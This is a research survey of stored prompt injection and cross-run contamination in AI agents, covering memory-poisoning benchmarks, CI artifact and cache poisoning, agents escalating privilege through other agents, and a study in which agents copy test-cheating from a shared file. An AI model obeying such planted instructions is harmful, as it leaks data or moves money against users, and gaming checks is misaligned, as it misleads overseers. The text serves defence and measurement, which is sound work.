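Two agents are too few to establish a general rule, since OpenClaw and HERMES differ in many other respects. Xie and colleagues tested the part about recall better by comparing storage places within one agent system. They ran a benchmark of 486 shopping, travel and finance cases on five models. The agent recalled the text every time when it was stored in a place the agent always loads, but only about half the time when the agent had to search for it. In 79% of the failures to recall, the agent had not run a search.

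The five models also failed at different stages. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 stored the attacker's text 37% of the time but acted on it every time it recalled the text. Llama 3.1 8B stored it 96% of the time and acted on 40% of what it recalled. Across all models and cases, the attack succeeded from start to finish 41.9% of the time.

Success also depended heavily on the attacker's aim. Attacks meant to plant a false fact succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 36% for those meant to change the agent's actions and 7% for those meant to change its preferences. Xie and colleagues suggest that an agent readily accepts a new fact as background, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose.

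MPBench's absolute rates need some caution because they come from a single model and could be quite different on another. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers also placed the attacker's text next to the user's request, in a block marked as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it with its own tools. This simplifies how such text would arrive in practice.

### Five memory systems over many sessions

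MPBench tests one later session per case, but an assistant in daily use has many, and each one changes the memory again. Yang and colleagues built *MemoryDojo* (November 2026) to follow a poisoned memory through such a series. It has 155 trajectories (sequences of tasks), each with 3 to 60 sessions. The tasks cover office work, travel, banking and Slack, and 93 of the trajectories draw all their tasks from just one of these domains.

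The researchers connected the same agent to five memory systems. A-MEM keeps linked notes on past sessions. Graphiti stores a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta has a small core memory that the agent always sees, plus archives that it searches. Mem0 extracts separate facts from each session, and Memora links such facts to the records they came from. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The attacker's text appeared once, in a tool result during the first task, and contained an instruction to do something easy to check, such as make a small bank transfer or email a particular address.

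The next table gives the results for the 93 single-domain trajectories in which the researchers had not adapted the attacker's text to any memory system.

| Memory system | Stored the text | Recalled it in later tasks | Agent acted after recall | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92% | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% |
| Memora | 97.85% | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% |
| Letta | 98.92% | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% |
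| Mem0 | 60.75% | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% |
| Graphiti | 98.39% | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. For A-MEM,

0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.210

which matches the reported 21.02% apart from rounding. The trajectories contain 802 tasks, of which 93 come first, leaving 709 later ones. A-MEM therefore brought the text back in about 637 tasks, and the agent acted on it in about 149. The storage rate isn't part of the product because the recall rate already counts every later task, including those in trajectories where the memory never stored the text.

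Graphiti and A-MEM both stored the attacker's text in nearly every run, and the agent was almost equally likely to act on it once it was recalled. But Graphiti recalled it in only a third of later tasks, so far fewer tasks went wrong than with A-MEM. In a banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only facts about relations, which omitted the attacker's instruction. A-MEM searches notes that can keep much of a session's text, so it is more likely to return the instruction.

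Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the attacker's text, possibly because a language model extracted facts from each session and sometimes left the instruction out. In Memora, a harmless fact that matched the user's request could bring back the session record it was linked to, which contained the attacker's text.

With Letta, the agent acted on the text in 15% of later tasks, but this average doesn't show how unevenly the harm was distributed. Only 17% of trajectories had any harmful actions, and those trajectories tended to have them repeatedly. With A-MEM, 46% of trajectories had at least one harmful action.

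The attacker's text also spread within the memory. In about 40% of the tasks where A-MEM recalled it, at least one entry containing it was written after the original. The researchers had kept recalled text out of the records they fed back into memory, so the system was not just copying its old entries. For example, an agent that obeyed the attacker's instruction could record having done so, and the memory would then hold both the instruction and an apparent precedent for it. Deleting the original entry would leave the later ones in place.

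### Other domains and longer histories

Yang and colleagues also ran the single-domain tests with texts they had tuned to each memory system. The share of later tasks affected rose in all five systems, from 15% to 46% with Letta but only from 8% to 9% with Graphiti.

Two further sets of trajectories are closer to how people use a general assistant. One set has 31 trajectories, with tasks drawn from all four domains. The other uses the same mixed sequences but starts with a memory that already contains harmless conversation, averaging 48 sessions and about 500 messages.

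The researchers don't state which texts they used in these two sets, but they almost certainly used the tuned ones. They write that the attack reached fewer trajectories in the mixed set than in the single-domain tests, which is true only when the mixed set is compared with the tuned single-domain results. With A-MEM, for example, the attack succeeded at least once in 47% of mixed trajectories, compared with 71% of single-domain trajectories for the tuned text and 46% for the plain one. The table therefore uses the tuned single-domain results for comparison. Each figure in the table is the share of later tasks affected.

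| Memory system | One domain | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% |
| Memora | 29.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Letta | 46.3% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | 9.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Most of the fall in the mixed set came from tasks outside the domain the attacker had targeted. A-MEM still recalled the text in 66% of those tasks, compared with 82% of tasks in the target domain. But the agent acted on 5% of the recalls outside the domain, compared with 27% within it. An instruction about bank transfers apparently had little effect when the user was asking about a hotel.

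A long history mainly reduced recall, because the attacker's text had to compete with many harmless memories. A-MEM's recall rate fell from 70% to 38%, while the agent remained about as likely to act on what it recalled. Letta changed the most, with its recall rate falling from 56% to 8% and the agent never acting on the text. It had been the most vulnerable system in the mixed set, because anything that enters its core memory stays in the agent's context. The researchers suggest that the existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to core memory.

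These low rates per task add up over a long trajectory. With Memora, the agent carried out the attacker's aim at least once in 45% of trajectories that began with a long history.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with harmless sessions after the attack, rather than before it as in that test. Among cases where the memory had initially kept the attacker's rule, the agent followed it 70% of the time with one model and 62.5% with another. After four unrelated sessions, the rates fell to 60% and 50%. At one session a day, a planted rule could therefore still affect the agent after several days of ordinary work.

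### False memories in the models behind commercial assistants

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as Kimi and DeepSeek. For most of the work, they ran the models with instructions and memory tools that imitated those of the real products, rather than using the products themselves.

The researchers took real documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, added text meant to plant a false memory about the user, and asked the model an ordinary question about each one. They prepared 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal circumstances in 500 pairs, and how an agent should carry out the user's tasks in the other 200.

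The table's storage columns show results when the model itself decided what to save. The last two columns show the success rate of the whole attack when the later request was related to the false memory and a separate model chose which memories to recall.

| Model | Stored, personal memories | Stored, agent tasks | Whole attack, personal memories | Whole attack, agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
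| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 41% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 58% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 52% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 74% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 69% | 66% |

The whole-attack figures in the columns on the right can't be derived directly from the columns on the left. They come from a separate calculation with one fixed version of the attack, which some models stored less often. GPT-5.4, for example, stored 81% of the relevant agent-task memories in that calculation.

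Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mainly when storing memories. In cases where it saved nothing about agent tasks, it openly refused 61% of the time, while the other models usually ignored the planted text without telling the user. But once the researchers put a false memory into its context, Claude acted on it in 60% of related agent tasks, a high rate even though it was the lowest among the six models.

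Relevance mattered, as in *MemoryDojo*. When the false memory was in context, agents acted on it in 79% of related tasks and 12% of unrelated ones. The rate was 45.5% across all 1,200 agent sessions, half of which involved unrelated tasks. The 60–89% range in the paper's abstract covers only related tasks.

Pulipaka and colleagues provide more evidence that the memory software matters. When a separate model chose which memories to recall, it brought back false memories about agent tasks in 13–19% of unrelated requests. A similarity search, which always returns a fixed number of memories, brought them back in at least 98%. The researchers also gave the same conversations to five small models that decided what to save. The share of false memories saved ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These models saw the user's question and the assistant's reply but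 not the document, so they could save a false claim only if the assistant had repeated some of it.

To check that the imitation products were realistic, the researchers tried 25 attacks in each of three real web interfaces, but did not test the Gemini app. The assistant saved the false memory 24 times on ChatGPT, 24 times on Claude and 22 times on Kimi. All the attacks had already worked in the imitation setting, so the results confirm that the setting was realistic but don't give a success rate for attacks in general. The checks covered only whether the assistant saved the memory, not what it did later.

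### What each rate counts

MPBench and *MemoryDojo* both report a "retrieval success rate" but define it differently. In MPBench, it is the share of stored instructions that changed the agent's later behaviour. In *MemoryDojo*, it is the share of later tasks in which the text was retrieved, whether or not the agent obeyed it. OpenClaw's 17% and A-MEM's 90% therefore measure different things.

Suppose a researcher makes 100 attempts to poison an agent's memory and tests one later session after each. The memory stores the text in 50 cases and recalls it in 40 of those, and the agent acts on it in 20. The attack's success rate is 20% of all attempts, 40% of the stored cases and 50% of the recalled ones. All three figures are correct, and at least one of the studies uses each way of calculating the rate.

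| Study | Models | Later sessions in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues, MPBench | GPT-OSS-120B | One related request for each case in which the memory stored the instruction |
| Xie and colleagues | Five models | One request for each valid attempt, for the overall rate |
| Yang and colleagues, *MemoryDojo* | GPT-5.6 Luna in the main tests | Every later task, whether or not the memory stored the text |
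| Pulipaka and colleagues, *Hidden in Memory* | Six models | Sessions with the memory in context for the usage rate; every case for the whole attack |
| Wang and colleagues, *MemHarmBench* | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | One task for each case in which the memory kept the complete rule |

The main result of *MemHarmBench* is that OpenClaw and Claude Code followed an outsider's rule in 59–76% of later tasks, but this rate excludes cases where the memory had not kept the rule. The first task also included an explicit request to adopt a convention for the agent's work, and the agent got a second chance if it had not saved one. This is a sensible way to collect enough stored rules to study, but it encourages the agent to save a rule much more than a simple request to summarize a web page would.

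In a smaller test with Claude Haiku 5.5, Wang and colleagues exposed the agent to the poisoned page once and counted every run. The agent's memory kept the attacker's rule in 60% of runs, and the agent later made the attacker's choice in 42.5%. After a harmless version of the page, it made the same choice in 2.5% of runs, so the planted rule accounts for nearly all of those choices.

A conditional rate can also rest on very few cases. In the whole-attack calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent acted on all three of the related agent-task memories that it had stored and recalled.

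Results can differ between models that use the same memory system. With Letta and the tuned texts, GLM-5.3 Flash received the attacker's text in every later task and acted on it in 15% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna received it in 72% and acted on it in 46%. MPBench's comparison of OpenClaw and HERMES applies to only one model, so the gap between them might be narrower or wider with another.

The criteria for a poisoned memory also differ. *MemoryDojo* counts a memory as poisoned if it contains even part of the instruction's meaning, whereas *MemHarmBench* requires the complete rule, including when it applies and to what. Most of the studies use a language model for these judgments, and in *MemoryDojo* the judge was the same model as the main agent. This is less of a problem for judging the agent's actions, because an action such as a bank transfer either happened or didn't. Xie and colleagues used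 fixed checks where they could, and human reviewers agreed with their judge model on more than 98% of a sample of cases.

Results can still be compared within a study. A-MEM and Graphiti were tested with the same tasks, agent model and judge, so the difference between their recall rates is informative, even though neither rate predicts what would happen in a particular product.

### Shared memory and permissions

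MPBench leaves out memory shared by several users, which Dash and colleagues treat as a stronger threat model and a separate question. Their rates therefore describe an attack on one user's later sessions, and don't cover a feature such as Copilot Memory, where one person's agent can record a fact that a colleague's agent then reads.

MINJA covers shared memory, but its attacker and victim are both ordinary users of the same agent. The attack reaches another user's request but not a more powerful run. In AgentPoison, the attacker writes to the memory directly, so there is no low-trust run.

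The 2026 benchmarks mostly keep permissions constant between sessions. Xie and colleagues start the later session in the same environment, with the same 14 tools. Yang and colleagues vary the kind of task but report no change in what the agent is allowed to do. In *MemHarmBench*, the affected party can be the owner of a project or an outside company as well as the user. In one group of its cases, 85% of the later plans included the attacker's setting for code, data or configuration, again counting only cases where the memory had kept the rule. However, these plans were made in a test environment, and the later session had no special permission to carry them out.

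*Hidden in Memory* comes closest to testing a change in privilege between sessions. In its agent-task cases, the first session was a chat about a document, and the later one ran in a simulated OpenClaw environment with tools for jobs such as server administration. In these cases, agents carried out or attempted the attacker's aim in 27 of 30 sessions. But the researchers moved the false memories into the agent's memory file themselves. The experiment therefore shows what a more capable agent may do with a false memory from a chat, but not how often real systems let a chat assistant write to such an agent's memory.

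## Files, records and artifacts passed between agent runs

Runs often pass files and records to one another on purpose. A workflow that posts test results needs those results from the workflow that ran the tests, and a support agent has to read what customers write. GitHub could make its shared cache read-only for workflows that outsiders start, because those workflows can do their jobs without saving to it. A similar ban on passing files and records would stop the work that depends on them, so the receiving run has to establish who influenced the material or check it before use.

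### Artifacts from unprivileged workflows

A project that accepts outsiders' pull requests has to build and test their code, which is risky, and then report the result, which requires write access. GitHub Security Lab recommends splitting this work between two workflows. The first builds the code without secrets or write access. When it finishes, the `workflow_run` trigger starts the second, which has more permissions. TanStack adopted this trigger after its attack.

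The privileged workflow usually receives the build results as an artifact. An outsider can use a pull request to change the build workflow, and so control the artifact. A pull request can also change the event that starts the earlier workflow. Security Lab found that some maintainers had not realised this, and thought their privileged workflow was safe because it followed a release, which outsiders could not make.

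Artifact poisoning means placing harmful content in an artifact that another workflow will use. GitHub Security Lab (2024) documents a weakness that allowed this in RSSHub, an open-source tool for making news feeds. An unprivileged workflow saved a test version of the software as an artifact, and a privileged workflow unpacked it for further tests. The artifact was supposed to contain one file, but the privileged workflow didn't check for others before unpacking everything into the project's folder. An outsider's files could replace the project's own there and run with full write access to the repository. Khan had found the same lack of checking in restored cache entries. Alvaro Muñoz of Security Lab reported the weakness on 29 July 2024, and the project fixed it on 25 September. Muñoz demonstrated the problem but reported no actual attack.

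In 2022, the security company Legit Security found a vulnerable workflow in the Rust programming language project. The workflow had access to secrets and downloaded an artifact, a library that another repository had built. The download tool did not distinguish that repository's own builds from builds in a stranger's fork, so anyone with a GitHub account could have supplied the library. Rust's security team switched off workflows in the affected repository on the day it received the report, and fixed the problem 11 days later. More than 12,000 repositories depended on the same tool. Miggo reproduces an advisory on the tool that recommends upgrading it or explicitly excluding forks.

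GitHub responded to Legit Security by adding details of an artifact's origin to the interface that such tools use. These details are a label in Denning's terms, but GitHub added no rule requiring anyone to act on them. It did not consider the underlying practice a significant risk and left the checking to workflow authors.

GitHub's *Secure use reference* advises treating artifacts from other workflows "with caution". Security Lab recommends unpacking an artifact in a temporary folder, where it can't overwrite the project's files, and checking that the contents have the expected form. For example, a privileged workflow that needs only a pull request number can reject anything that isn't a number. Costa and colleagues limit an attacker in a similar way by restricting a model's answers to a fixed format. Checking the format is less useful when the artifact is a program, because a harmful program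 can have the same format as a harmless one.

Security Lab found workflows in Amazon's Karpenter provider and Cloudflare's Workers SDK that relied on a check that the repository had the right owner. That check always passes, because a workflow started through `workflow_run` runs in the project's own repository, regardless of who influenced the artifact.

Nobody has published a count of workflows open to artifact poisoning. GitHub reports that through its research it has helped secure more than 75 workflows and disclosed more than 90 vulnerabilities, but these totals include every type of workflow flaw.

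### Files in a shared workspace

Coding agents on a developer's computer take some of their settings and instructions from files in the project folder. The settings can determine which commands an agent may run without asking, and the instructions describe in ordinary language how it should work. Developers often use several agents on the same code, for instance to have one review another's work, so each agent can usually access the others' settings and instruction files.

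Rehberger had shown that a prompt injection could make some coding agents rewrite their own settings and escape their restrictions. Vendors then began requiring the user's permission for such changes, but in 2025 he found that this protection did not cover other agents' files. Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* describes how a prompt injection could make GitHub Copilot change Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it would load the change and run the attacker's code. Claude Code could then alter Copilot's settings.

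The attack let an agent act without the user approval it would normally need, because Copilot could write another agent's settings as freely as any other project file. The attacker doesn't necessarily gain access to new files, since both agents may run under the same user account.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to fix immediately but said it might improve the protections. Kaplan (2026) arrived at the same technique before learning of Rehberger's work, and argues in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that it remains effective even as agents get better at protecting themselves.

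Rehberger recommends keeping each agent's configuration where other agents can't easily reach it, and having agents propose file changes before making them. He thinks the most practical step for now is to require approval for writes to hidden files and folders, where tools often keep their settings. Biba's write rule would go further and bar any run that has read a stranger's text from changing a file that a more trusted agent takes instructions from.

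Instruction files are harder to protect this way, because agents are supposed to update some of them. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that untrusted material rarely caused an agent to overwrite its own trusted files. However, harmful text already in those files could influence the agent and persist across sessions. An agent that rarely overwrites its own instructions is therefore only partly protected, because something else may change them. Another agent did so in Rehberger's case, and a package's installation code did so in Cisco's MemoryTrap.

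A repository can also carry harmful instructions to everyone who works with a copy of it. In a project that reviews changes, a maintainer would have to approve an outsider's instruction file. A developer who opens a stranger's repository does not have that protection, because the stranger may have written every file, including the agent's instructions.

The machine that runs the jobs can be a shared workspace. GitHub's own machines start fresh for each job, but many organisations run workflows on machines they maintain themselves. GitHub warns that untrusted code can persistently compromise such a machine, so that later jobs run on a machine an outsider controls. Replacing the machine after every job helps only if no other job runs on it before the replacement. GitHub therefore lets organisations register a machine for at most one job, though reusing the hardware can still expose data from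 earlier jobs.

### Comments that start another agent

On GitHub, posting a comment can start a workflow, so a comment can serve as a command as well as a record. Lisichkin (2026), who works for the security company Pillar Security, describes in *I'll Just Call You* how this exposed the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit for Python, a toolkit for building agents.

One agent in the repository triaged pull requests from the public and could add comments and labels. A separate agent, based on Gemini, took instructions from comments, but only if the commenter had a recognised role in the project. Google had connected the triage agent to an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so the Gemini agent's access check accepted its comments. An outsider who could influence what the triage agent posted could therefore start the Gemini agent and tell it what to do.

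The check verified which account had posted a comment, but not who had influenced the comment's text. Under Biba's low-water mark policy, reading a pull request would have lowered the triage agent's integrity level to that of the public, so the agent could not have started the restricted agent, whatever its account's status.

Lisichkin tested the chain in a project built to imitate Google's. The real triage agent could probably be misled too, since another researcher had already got it to repeat planted text in public. The restricted agent had more tools than its maintainers had apparently intended, which let Lisichkin obtain its access token. The token allowed editing other people's comments and submitting or dismissing reviews, but not changing the project's code. Lisichkin used it in the test project to make a malicious change look as if it had passed review.

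Google declined to pay a reward, because an attacker would still have had to deceive a maintainer into merging the change. It credited the report and tightened the repository's configuration.

Within days of the discovery, the repository gained two more agents related in the same way. One analysed issues from the public, and the other wrote fixes when someone with a recognised role asked for them. The analysing agent used the same collaborator account, so it could request fixes itself. This time the restricted run held the account's long-lived token and a key to Google's cloud services. Lisichkin showed that the token could be stolen, but could not tell from public information whether it allowed changes to the main branch.

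The affected workflows were gone from the repository by 2 July 2026. Google confirmed that the exposed cloud key gave access to its Vertex AI service, among other things, within a project used only for managing GitHub. It considered the impact limited because code had to pass through an internal import and review before it reached the codebase. Those checks help protect the software that Google ships, but they would not have kept the token or the key secret.

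Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of using one agent to attack another in a production system. The configuration was in production, but the attack on the Gemini agent was in a test project. Nine months earlier, researchers had described agents enlisting more powerful agents in business software.

### Tickets and database records

Companies use ServiceNow to handle internal requests and other business records. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find one another and share work. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November that the security company AppOmni had found a way to misuse this feature through what it called second-order prompt injection. An attacker could get agents to copy sensitive data out of the company, change records or raise someone's privileges.

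TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* explains that a ServiceNow agent with few privileges could recruit one with more. The default settings made this possible by grouping agents into teams whose members could discover each other. According to AppOmni, the attack worked even with ServiceNow's protective features enabled.

AppOmni's Aaron Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from the default options. Customers therefore have to change the configuration. AppOmni recommends that they have a person supervise agents as they work, disable settings that let agents override this supervision, and separate agents by duty. It also recommends monitoring, and sells a product for it. Separating duties addresses the cause most directly because it prevents an agent from finding and recruiting a more powerful one.

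A 2025 demonstration involving Supabase, a database service, shows how an ordinary record can link two levels of access. The security company General Analysis set up a customer support system, and Pomerium describes its three kinds of user. A customer could create tickets and messages but do little else. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. A developer used the coding agent Cursor, which connected to the database with a role that bypassed the rules on who could see each row.

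The attacker, acting as a customer, wrote instructions in a ticket. When the developer asked their agent to show recent tickets, it treated the instructions as a request, read private data and wrote it into the same ticket, where the attacker could see it. Pomerium notes that nobody violated a database permission and calls this a confused deputy.

The human support worker could have read the same ticket safely, because the support role couldn't open the private tables. Willison (2025) points out that a single connection gave the agent everything the attack needed: private data, exposure to a stranger's instructions and a way to send data back. Meta's Rule of Two would have required supervision for such a run.

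A Supabase engineer replied in July on the discussion forum Hacker News. The company was working on finer permissions that would let users choose which services an agent could reach and whether it could read or write. It also planned clearer warnings and a model to detect injection attempts, which the engineer acknowledged would be imperfect. Without write access, the agent could still have read the private data, but it could not have written the data into the ticket. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

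Supabase returned to the subject in September 2025 in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Supabase describes the demonstration as stored prompt injection, in which harmful text stays in a database until an agent reads it. It does not dispute that the scenario could occur with the set-up General Analysis used.

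### Measuring stored injections across sessions

Xie and colleagues designed their benchmark to cover three kinds of storage: an agent's memory, files in its workspace, and data held by the applications it uses. They compare stored prompt injection to stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a website saves an attacker's text and another visitor's browser later runs it as code. In both, the attacker doesn't need to be present when the attack takes effect or know what the victim will ask for.

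The attacker in their threat model can reach the agent only through its normal inputs. Each of the 486 cases has two sessions. In the first, the agent receives the attacker's request and may write to storage. The researchers then delete the conversation, keep the stored data and open a new session with an innocent request. They ran every case three times.

The overall success rate is the product of three shares:

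success = w × r × a

Here w is the share of attempts in which the agent stored the harmful content, r is the share of stored cases in which it entered the later session, and a is the share of those in which it had the intended effect. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the finance cases,

0.988 × 0.987 × 0.754 ≈ 0.735

which agrees with the reported 73.6% apart from rounding. The table gives each model's simple average over the shopping, travel and finance cases. Because these are averages of separate results, multiplying across a row doesn't exactly reproduce the last column.

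| Model | Stored | Entered the later session | Had the intended effect | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 98% | 67% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 68% | 89% | 79% | 47% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48% | 96% | 89% | 40% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 83% | 78% | 63% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 72% | 25% | 17% |

GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7 had the same overall rate for different reasons. GLM-5.1 stored less than half of the harmful content but usually acted on what it later retrieved, so blocking writes would help it most. MiniMax-M2.7 lost more of the content at each later stage. Across the models, 71% of the failures to store harmful content were open refusals. When harmful content entered a later session but had no effect, the most common reason (53% of cases) was that the agent kept to its existing decision criteria.

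These storage rates seem to conflict with *Bad Memory*, which found that outside material rarely got an agent to overwrite its trusted files. Part of the reason is probably that Xie and colleagues gave the text to the agent as a request, which an agent is more likely to follow than text it finds in a document. Their benchmark also includes places that an agent routinely writes to, not just protected instruction files. The results are therefore a better guide to a service that strangers can talk to directly than to a coding agent that reads a hostile web page.

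The researchers also tested four openly available prompt-injection detectors. These flagged between 0% and 15% of the attacks in the first session and, in the later session, between 0.4% and 36% of those whose harmful content had been stored and loaded. A planted price or policy may look like ordinary data, which would make it hard to detect without information about its source. The researchers didn't test commercial filters, such as Amazon's, which could do better.

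The Supabase demonstration and Lisichkin's work show a gain in privilege between sessions, which the benchmark doesn't measure. But each tested a particular configuration, and neither gives a success rate.

### Cheating copied from a shared record

Shared files can also spread bad behaviour when no outsider is involved. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies agents that cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered each one, fixing its design and planned analysis in advance.

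The agents solved programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade code written just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Agents in teams could also open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most experiments, the file labelled each submission as accepted or rejected, depending on whether it passed the visible tests.

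When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the file contained anything. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't end it, and later agents could still learn from the rejected cheat how to pass the test. When the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated.

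Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw six neighbours' previous code, without labels. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments with planted files, because after the first round the agents' own choices determined who had a cheating neighbour. Cheating also depended on the problem, as none of the 3,055 agents working on the second one cheated.

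No agent in these experiments gained a permission. Agents imitated teammates that had the same tools and rules, and the file accurately recorded what those teammates had done. An integrity label based on who wrote each entry would not have helped, because every writer was as trusted as every reader. The fault was in the automatic check, which marked forbidden work as accepted, or "endorsed" it in the terms of Costa and colleagues.

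Seeing an accepted cheat had a more lasting effect within a conversation than across runs. Of the agents that had seen one, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent received only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat stored in shared memory would have a lasting effect.

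About 80% of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against treating these results as a fixed ranking of models, because Hu and colleagues found in a different setting that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The effect of a warning depended heavily on where it appeared. When the cheat had no label, a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat cut the number of agents cheating from 54 to 18 of 84. In an experiment with cheats labelled as accepted, a note in the shared file had almost no effect, and 78 of 84 agents cheated instead of 81. Even a chat warning did much less when the cheat was labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends using hidden tests before labelling any work as accepted, and suggests that researchers test whether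 deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the copying.

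## Isolating build caches

A build cache is easier to isolate than a shared file or a support ticket because it only saves time. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, a job should always be able to download or rebuild its files when no cache is available. A CI service can therefore deny a run access to the cache, and the run will usually still work, but more slowly.

### The June 2026 rule

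On 26 June 2026 GitHub changed the credential that each workflow run receives for the cache. As GitHub explained in its announcement, a run now gets a read-only token when two things are true:

- Someone who isn't a collaborator on the repository can trigger the event that started the run.
- The run uses the default branch's cache.

An ordinary pull request from a stranger meets only the first condition, because its run saves to a separate cache that the default branch can't restore. A maintainer's push to main meets only the second, so both runs can still save their caches.

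GitHub checks the event and the branch when it issues the token. The run can still restore files, but if it tries to save to the default branch's cache, the cache service rejects the write, a warning appears in the log and the job continues. The permissions declared in the workflow file, which gave no protection at TanStack or Cline, do not affect whether the run can save.

According to its caching reference, GitHub applies the first condition through a fixed list of seven events. Only runs triggered by those events can write to the default branch's cache.

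| Event | What starts the run |
|---|---|
| `push` | Someone adds changes to the repository |
| `schedule` | A timer |
| `workflow_dispatch` | Someone starts the workflow by hand |
| `repository_dispatch` | An outside program with the right credentials sends a request |
| `delete` | Someone deletes a branch or tag |
| `registry_package` | Someone publishes or updates a package in GitHub's own registry |
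| `page_build` | GitHub builds the project's website |

These events normally require write access to the project, except for the timer, which follows a schedule in the workflow file that outsiders can't change. Every other event that uses the default branch's cache, such as a new issue, a comment or `pull_request_target`, gives the run read-only access to it. Because GitHub lists only the events it trusts, any event type it adds later should start out read-only.

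The list depends on the kind of event, not on who caused it. A maintainer's comment starts a read-only run just as a stranger's does, and a scheduled run can write even if it reads strangers' bug reports.

GitHub expects the change to slow only a small set of workflows, those that used to save to main's cache after a low-trust event. They can still restore from that cache, but when nothing matches, they have to download their packages again on every run. GitHub suggests adding a second workflow, triggered by a push, to keep the cache up to date. This uses some machine time and gives the maintainers another file to look after.

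### Where the known attacks would have stopped

The rule would have stopped the TanStack attack at 11:29, when the workflow that measured the libraries' size saved the poisoned entry. The outsider's code would still have run, because the rule doesn't restrict what a workflow builds. But the cache would have held nothing from the attacker when the release workflow ran that evening. Linsley considered three weaknesses necessary to the attack, and the rule removes only one of them, outsiders' ability to write to the cache.

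At Cline, a stranger's issue could still have misled the triage agent into running the stranger's code. But a new issue isn't one of the seven events, so the run could not have saved anything to the cache that the nightly release restored, and the stranger could not have reached the publishing tokens this way. The Claude API key and the agent's permission to write to issues would have been as exposed as before.

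In the earlier example with three runs and one cache, GitHub's rule, like Biba's policy, stops the labelling run from saving. But it doesn't protect the release run from the test run, because both use main's cache and any contributor with write access can start a run that saves there. The rule therefore falls short of the isolation that SLSA's Build Level 3 requires.

The Codex case is harder to judge because it is unclear whether Depi's researchers tested their chain before or after the 26 June change. They published in November, but researchers often wait months for a company to fix a problem before publishing. If they tested before the change, the change has since closed the cache step they describe. If they tested afterwards, they must have obtained write access some other way, and the rule is weaker than the TanStack and Cline cases suggest. Until the test date is known, the Codex chain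 is not evidence that the rule fails.

### The cache-mode setting

The June rule protects even maintainers who have never heard of cache poisoning. In September GitHub added a workflow setting called `cache-mode` for those who want more protection, as Gooding (2026) reported on 16 September in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*. GitHub's *Cache action* (2019), which saves and restores caches, had gained support for the setting in July.

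GitHub described the design in its earlier request for comments. A project can give the setting one of three values, for a whole workflow or for a single job.

| Value | Can the job restore? | Can the job save? | Example in GitHub's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `write` (the default) | Yes | Yes | A release job |
| `read` | Yes | No | A check on pull requests |
| `none` | No | No | A workflow that runs an AI agent |

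As with the June rule, the restriction is in the token and the cache service checks it, so no step in the job can override it. The job also receives its cache mode, so its tools can skip compressing files they cannot save.

The default is `write`, so existing workflows keep working as before, but the setting does nothing for a project until somebody edits its workflow. For an agent that reads public text, `none` adds protection beyond the June rule even when the run is already read-only, because it prevents the agent from reading a password that someone has left in the cache.

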